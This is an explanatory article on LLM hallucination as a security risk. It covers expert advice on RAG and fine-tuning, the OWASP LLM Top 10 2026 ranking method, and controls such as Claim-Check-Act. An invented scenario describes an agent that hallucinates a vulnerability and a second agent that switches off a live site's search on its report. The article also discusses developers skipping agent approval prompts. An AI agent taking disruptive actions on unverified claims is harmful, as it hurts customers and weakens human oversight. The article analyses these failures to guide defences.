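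Those tasks are harder than looking up a refund period. A legal question may involve several court decisions, and the tool has to work out what each one decided and whether it still applies. A programmer's request often doesn't name the package that would solve the problem, so the retriever has less information to search with. Exabeam's assistant has an easier task because it receives the facts of one incident. Wilson's advice therefore works best for narrow applications, and he seems to agree. In his 2025 talk in Las Vegas, he still called RAG "your best friend" for avoiding hallucinations, but added "if you do it right" and told developers to limit what their application covers. On the podcast, he had also recommended LLMs for brainstorming, where a made-up idea "might be a feature rather than a bug".

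### Fine-tuning and reasoning models

For the Las Vegas talk, Wilson updated slides he had used a year earlier and left the crossed-out items visible, including fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller set of examples, such as legal texts or a company's past support conversations. Parameter-efficient tuning, which OWASP recommends in both editions, lowers the cost by adjusting only a small number of the model's internal values, or a small set of added ones. On the podcast, Wilson had said a model fine-tuned on legal textbooks would have better intuition about law and be less likely to hallucinate. In Las Vegas he called fine-tuning "a bad idea" for anyone who doesn't work at a company like OpenAI or DeepMind. He said that it was very expensive and that, according to most studies, which he didn't name, it damages a model's built-in safeguards.

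The package study by Spracklen and colleagues supports him only in part. In the Python test, fine-tuning reduced invented packages by a larger proportion than RAG did, though on different models. It also halved the model's coding score. So fine-tuning can reduce a specific fault while making the product much worse at its main task, and a company that measures only the fault won't notice. The experiment did not test Wilson's claim about safeguards.

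A simpler objection to fine-tuning a refund bot is that the shop can edit a web page in a minute, but a model fine-tuned on the old policy may keep repeating it until someone retrains it. Fine-tuning is better suited to teaching a model a format or a specialist vocabulary. Wilson's rule is a reasonable default for most companies, though "bad idea" is too strong for a company with a narrow task and good tests. OWASP's 2025 entry still lists fine-tuning second, after RAG.

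Wilson also replaced his advice on chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to write out intermediate steps before it answers. OWASP lists this technique under fine-tuning, although it changes the prompt, not the model. Wilson said the technique had become less relevant in 2025 because reasoning models now do it automatically. He added that a model that can check its own work, both by itself and against other sources, is much more likely to avoid misinformation.

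Checking its own work helps a model when the answer follows from the question. If a customer bought shoes on 3 May and has 14 days, a reasoning model can work out the deadline and catch an arithmetic error. It can't work out that the period is 14 days, because nothing in the question implies it, and it can't work out the birthdays in the work of Kalai and colleagues for the same reason. For facts like these, the model has to retrieve another source, with the same risk of finding an old page.

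The problem also persists in newer models. The five 2026 models that Churilov tested invented package names about as often as the commercial models of 2024, although his test did not isolate the effect of reasoning. Wilson told the Las Vegas audience that hallucinations had become less of a problem in two years but were "no closer to being fully solved".

### Reviewers who get tired

OWASP's 2025 entry recommends human oversight, especially for critical information, and training for reviewers so that they don't rely too much on AI output. This is an odd remedy for overreliance because the reviewers can overrely on AI too.

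Warnings and training have modest effects. Scientific American describes an experiment in which Boston University researchers warned students that ChatGPT tends to summarise academic sources inaccurately and struggles with complex maths, then had them use it for related tasks. Students who had read the warning about summaries were significantly more likely to check its summaries, but the warning about maths had no significant effect on the maths problems. So a general notice that "AI can make mistakes" may change behaviour less than a company hopes. The experiment measured whether students checked the output, but a person can check an answer and still miss the error.

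The court filings support the same conclusion, because invented citations keep turning up in them even though lawyers have a professional duty to check their citations and every published sanction is a warning. No one has counted the errors that lawyers caught in time, so the court cases can't show how often human review fails.

In Las Vegas, Wilson expressed doubts about a different kind of review, in which a person approves each action before an agent takes it. He said his opinions on this were "evolving". He asked how many in the audience used a setting in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, that skips approval requests, and told them they all did, because they "got sick of approving every stupid little decision". He also described attackers who flood human reviewers with requests. He said the reviewers fail before the agents do, because people need sleep and breaks.

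The arithmetic supports him. A reviewer who has an hour a day for 300 requests can spend 12 seconds on each. If the company requires approval only for the 20 that move money or delete data, the reviewer has three minutes for each, enough time to open and read the refund policy.

Wilson's alternative is a "human on the loop", who watches the system and can intervene but does not approve each step. He differs from OWASP less on this than on fine-tuning. OWASP's entry is about people who check facts, whereas he was mostly talking about people who approve actions, and he still wanted developers to decide where human control is needed. This supervision works when someone can undo a mistake in time. A shop can correct a wrong answer on its website the same afternoon, but it may not recover a refund that an agent has paid into the wrong account.

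## The 2026 edition: incident records against the expert vote

By the time OWASP revised the list again, many companies were running agents that could issue refunds or change code. The new edition is dated 3 August (OWASP, 2026). Wilson and Rock Lambros led it, according to Constantin's *The hardest AI security problems...* (2026). The document has 122 pages, up from 46, according to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a comparison of the two editions by the security company Citadelo. For the first time, the project checked its members' votes against records of actual incidents. Misinformation rose from ninth place to seventh.

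### How the ranking works

The project collected 7,714 incident records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms involving AI. It then built classifiers to sort the records into categories and found that 6,639 (86%) had enough detail to sort. Wilson told ReversingLabs, a software security company, that for the first time in three years "we had enough data for it to really weigh into the decision making".

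The vote still counts for three quarters of the ranking, and the incidents for one quarter. The project leaders explained that the list is a consensus product, and that one noisy year of data could wrongly override the judgement of hundreds of practitioners. They wanted incidents to be able to move an entry by a tier when the gap was wide, but not to change the whole list.

| Risk | 2025 | 2026 |
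|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 1 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | 2 |
| Excessive agency | 6 | 3 |
| Supply chain | 3 | 4 |
| Data and model poisoning | 4 | 5 |
| Unbounded consumption | 10 | 6 |
| Misinformation | 9 | 7 |
| Hidden context exposure (formerly system prompt leakage) | 7 | 8 |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | 8 | 9 |
| Improper output handling | 5 | 10 |

The vote and the incident record agreed on sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency. In an OWASP press release (2026), Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity calls excessive agency the clearest case of agreement. The vote and the record differed sharply on two other risks. Voters ranked misinformation near the bottom, although it was near the top in the incident record, according to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), an analysis by the security company Invicti. Voters ranked prompt injection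 first, but it would have dropped out of the top ten on incidents alone.

A simple model shows how far a quarter-weight can move an entry. Suppose, as an illustration, that the final score is a weighted average of an entry's rank in the vote, $v$, and its rank by incidents, $d$, and that the lowest score comes first:

$$s = 0.75\,v + 0.25\,d = v - \frac{v-d}{4}.$$

The incidents then move an entry's score a quarter of the way from its vote rank to its incident rank. If misinformation came ninth in the vote and second by incidents, it would score 7.25. It would overtake an entry that came eighth in the vote and ninth by incidents (8.25) and one that came seventh and tenth (7.75), but not one that came sixth and seventh (6.25), so it would finish seventh. If the vote and the incidents had equal weight, misinformation would score 5.5 and overtake the sixth-placed entry too.

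These ranks are invented, and OWASP's actual method is probably different, because this one would not keep prompt injection in first place. An entry ranked first in the vote and eleventh by incidents would score 3.5. If sensitive information disclosure ranked second in both, it would score 2 and come first overall. Prompt injection could still lead if the project averaged the size of each vote instead of the rank and prompt injection won by a wide margin.

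Misinformation's rise also depended on how other entries moved in the ranking. It passed three entries, including improper output handling, which fell from fifth to last. Unbounded consumption, in which attackers or runaway agents run up huge computing bills, overtook misinformation.

### From a wrong answer to a wrong action

In 2025 OWASP described overreliance as something that makes misinformation worse, but the 2026 definition includes the reliance itself. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, that definition covers false or misleading information that looks credible enough to influence a human decision, an automated workflow or an agent's action. A workflow or an agent can act on a false answer before any person reads it.

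According to Mend.io's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), model output inside companies now triggers tool calls, becomes code, describes the state of other systems, authorises actions and coordinates agents. The project leaders write that when output is used in these ways, "a wrong answer turns into a wrong action". The 2023 entry already mentioned systems that trust a model, but there are now far more of them.

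The ranking doesn't fully support this explanation, because it shows that misinformation was common in the records but not how many of those incidents involved a tool call. Records full of invented court citations would have produced the same ranking, even though those are cases of people believing a chatbot.

### Ground Claims Before Action and Claim-Check-Act

Citadelo describes two measures in the expanded entry. One, "Ground Claims Before Action", requires an application to base its output on authoritative and current sources before anything acts on it. The shop's old help article was official but out of date, so it would not qualify.

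"Claim-Check-Act" requires the application to verify a model's claim before anything acts on it. SecureFlag gives a more specific version for agents. Before a refund, a deletion or a change of permissions, the application should check the details of the request, whether it is authorised, and the current state of whatever the action will change. It should get that state from an authoritative source, not from what the user or the model said earlier in the conversation.

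Invicti gives the example of a coding assistant that looks through a company's code and files a ticket for anything that seems broken. It hallucinates a critical vulnerability, and an engineer spends three hours investigating it. With some invented details, the failure could go like this:

1. The assistant reads a search function and reports that it is open to SQL injection, an attack in which someone types database commands into a form and the application runs them. In fact, code in another file already makes such input harmless.
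2. The assistant files a critical ticket, which pages the engineer on call.
3. A second agent, whose job is to contain critical vulnerabilities, reads the ticket and switches off search on the live site.
4. Customers can't search until the engineer works out that the report was false.

There was no attacker, and both agents had permissions that their jobs plausibly required. The second agent had no way to tell the ticket from a real one.

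Under Claim-Check-Act, the assistant can't file tickets. It has to submit a claim that a program can test, naming the file, the line and an input that should trigger the flaw. The program confirms that the code exists and sends the input to a test copy of the site. The test copy treats the input as ordinary search text, so the claim fails and nobody gets paged.

A failed test doesn't prove that the code is safe, because the assistant may have found a real flaw and suggested the wrong input. The program should therefore move failed claims to a low-priority queue instead of deleting them. Suppose that 20 of the assistant's 100 reports are real, and that the check rejects 95% of the false reports and 10% of the real ones. Engineers then get 22 urgent tickets, 18 of them real. At three hours per false report, they waste 12 hours instead of 240. The other two real vulnerabilities stay in the low-priority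 queue, and the company has to decide whether that risk is acceptable.

Who does the checking also matters. Infosecurity Magazine summarises the measure as making sure the LLM verifies claims before acting, which could mean that the model checks itself. Mend.io argues that the checker should not come from the same model family as the writer, because the two would share blind spots. Mend.io sells code verification, but its argument is sound. Even a model from another company may repeat the first one's mistake, since the models in Churilov's test often invented the same package names although different companies had built them. Running the code on a test site avoids that problem.

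### Is this a security problem?

Some doubts about the category date from when it was called overreliance. On his personal site, Felipe Penha calls overreliance "more a user behavior risk than a technical exploit", and criticises the 2023 list for not clearly separating vulnerabilities in applications from basic limitations of models.

In the 2026 edition, OWASP treats misinformation as a failure of the whole system rather than carelessness by users. The ticket example supports this, because search went offline after one agent wrongly relied on another's report, and someone at the company had connected the two without a test in between. Penha's objection applies better to the New York lawyers, who kept defending the invented cases after others had questioned them.

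Another objection is that hallucination is an ordinary quality defect. A wrong formula in a spreadsheet can cost a company millions, and nobody calls it a vulnerability. Security specialists mostly deal with adversaries, who, unlike random errors, look for the weakest point and adapt when someone fixes it.

Wilson's 2023 argument about trust boundaries answers part of this, since the same check can stop a falsehood whether an attacker planted it or the model invented it. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre cites both risks as reasons to treat LLM output as untrusted. But the argument is persuasive only when false output reaches something that can do serious damage. If a shop's chatbot gives the wrong opening hours, that is a quality problem, and calling it a security problem adds little. The Air Canada case is awkward for Wilson because it looks more like a consumer protection case than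 a security incident.

The label also affects who pays for the fix. A security team can often delay a release, while a complaint about answer quality may be added to a long list of product bugs. When customers treat hallucination as a security risk, the security vendors whose blogs publicised the new ranking benefit, and so does Wilson's employer. Constantin advises readers to keep both of Wilson's roles in mind.

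Misinformation also overlaps with excessive agency. Infosecurity Magazine describes excessive agency as including damaging actions that follow "unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated outputs", and a hallucination can easily be an unexpected output. If a false answer is dangerous because an agent can act on it, a company could limit what the agent can do.

The two risks are still different. A support agent might be allowed to refund up to $100 because customers often need small refunds. If it wrongly concludes that a parcel never arrived and refunds $60, it has used reasonable permissions to act on a false claim. The limit kept the loss small, but only checking the delivery record would have prevented it. This distinction fits a diagram in the 2026 edition, where OWASP classes excessive agency as an amplifier, something that turns a small failure into a large one.

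OWASP's separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications, first published in December 2025, creates a bigger difficulty. The LLM list covers models used as components of an application, while the agentic list covers models that take actions, use tools and memory, and affect other systems. By that rule, an assistant that files tickets belongs at least partly on the agentic list. So OWASP's main new reason for taking misinformation seriously on the LLM list comes largely from applications it assigns to the agentic list. According to Invicti, the project leaders acknowledge that neither list is complete without the other.

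### What the incident counts measure

The number of public records for a risk depends on more than how dangerous it is. Roughly,

$$n = a\,(1-b)\,r,$$

where $a$ is the number of attacks or errors, $b$ is the share that defences stop, and $r$ is the share of the remainder that someone reports publicly. Suppose attackers make 100,000 attempts at prompt injection and defences stop 99.9% of them. If people report a tenth of the successes, the databases gain 10 records. Now suppose models make 1,000 harmful errors, checks catch 20%, and people again report a tenth of the rest. That produces 80 records, eight times as many, although there were a hundred times more attacks than errors.

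OWASP attributes prompt injection's low count to a "defense effect", in which teams work hard to prevent it, so fewer successful attacks reach a public database. This is plausible, but the count would also be low if experts overrated the risk. Companies' logs of attempted and blocked attacks could help settle the question.

Wilson told ReversingLabs that prompt injection once seemed comparable to SQL injection, which careful programmers can largely avoid, but that people now consider it as unavoidable as death and taxes. He also said attackers are improving their techniques faster than models are learning to detect them. If he is right, better models can't explain the low count. Either controls outside the model are the main reason for it, or many successful attacks never become public.

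Misinformation's high count probably depends a lot on which databases the project used. Vulnerability databases list flaws in particular software products, often before anyone has exploited them, and would seldom include an individual wrong answer. A database of AI harms collects cases in which AI hurt somebody, and false answers are an obvious example. Some are also unusually well documented. Courts, for example, publish the decisions that Charlotin collects in his database. If the project had used only vulnerability databases, misinformation would probably have ranked much lower.

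The classifiers may have added to the effect. If an attacker poisons a model's training data to make the model give false answers, a classifier could reasonably file the incident under poisoning or misinformation. The ticket example could count as misinformation or excessive agency. False output is often the part of a failure that outsiders see, so a classifier working from short public descriptions might choose misinformation too often.

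OWASP found that misinformation was frequent in the incident record, which isn't enough to support Mend.io's conclusion that the most expensive failures have no attacker. A $5,000 court penalty and a multimillion-dollar breach could each count as one incident.

The voters also miss some problems. Advait Patel, who created the security tool OWASP DockSec, told ReversingLabs that the vote reflects what practitioners worry about, while the incident data reflects what has caused harm. Security staff may also hear little about wrong answers, because customers complain to the support desk or a lawyer instead. The incident record is good evidence that false output does harm more often than the voters assumed, but much weaker evidence that misinformation should rank above or below other risks, such as supply chain attacks. Giving it a quarter of the weight therefore seems reasonable.

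### Wilson's enforceable controls

In the September press release from OWASP, Wilson says security teams should assume that AI will sometimes fail or be fooled. He recommends "putting enforceable controls around what these systems can access, decide and do". Constantin summarises four that he recommended in a column:

- read-only tools in place of general-purpose connectors;
- requests that run under the user's own limited identity;
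- a point between the model and other systems where software enforces the company's policy;
- human approval for anything that is hard to reverse.

Limiting approval to such actions is consistent with the doubts he expressed in his 2025 talk.

A control is enforceable if it works regardless of what the model outputs. An instruction not to delete files depends on the model following it, whereas a read-only tool can't delete anything. Dave Hayes of the software company FusionAuth told ReversingLabs that permissions can be deterministic even though the model is probabilistic. He said that if a fooled agent can reach only one record instead of the whole database, the result is a logged event rather than a breach.

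Larry Maccherone, founder of the company Lumenize, agrees with the project's advice in principle but fears that the industry will respond by adding more gates and approval steps. Reviewers can inspect ordinary software before its release because its behaviour is fixed. He argues that they can't approve an agent's behaviour in advance, because the agent generates it anew on every run. He would put the effort into detecting failures quickly, finding their causes, and letting the system adapt so that they don't happen again. He also questions the high rank of excessive agency, because an agent with fewer powers is less able to find and close its own security gaps, and he recommends "more agency — pointed at the right thing" instead.

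Maccherone is right that nobody can list everything an agent might do, but a permission doesn't require such a list. A read-only connection blocks every deletion, including those nobody thought of. Feedback usually arrives after the first failure, which may be too late if the agent has sent a payment to the wrong account. An agent that can repair itself could also act on a hallucinated fault, much as the second agent did when it switched off a working search function.

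His criticism is stronger when a false answer stays within an agent's permissions. Wilson's controls would cap the support agent's refund, but most of them would not reveal whether the parcel had arrived. Air Canada's chatbot only gave advice, so read-only tools and approval for irreversible actions would not have helped. A policy check might have, if it had compared the answer with the airline's refund page. Feedback would probably have missed the mistake, because a wrong answer about refunds doesn't trigger an error message and some customers never find out that it was wrong. To get useful feedback, an airline would have to regularly check a sample of its chatbot's answers against its own rules.
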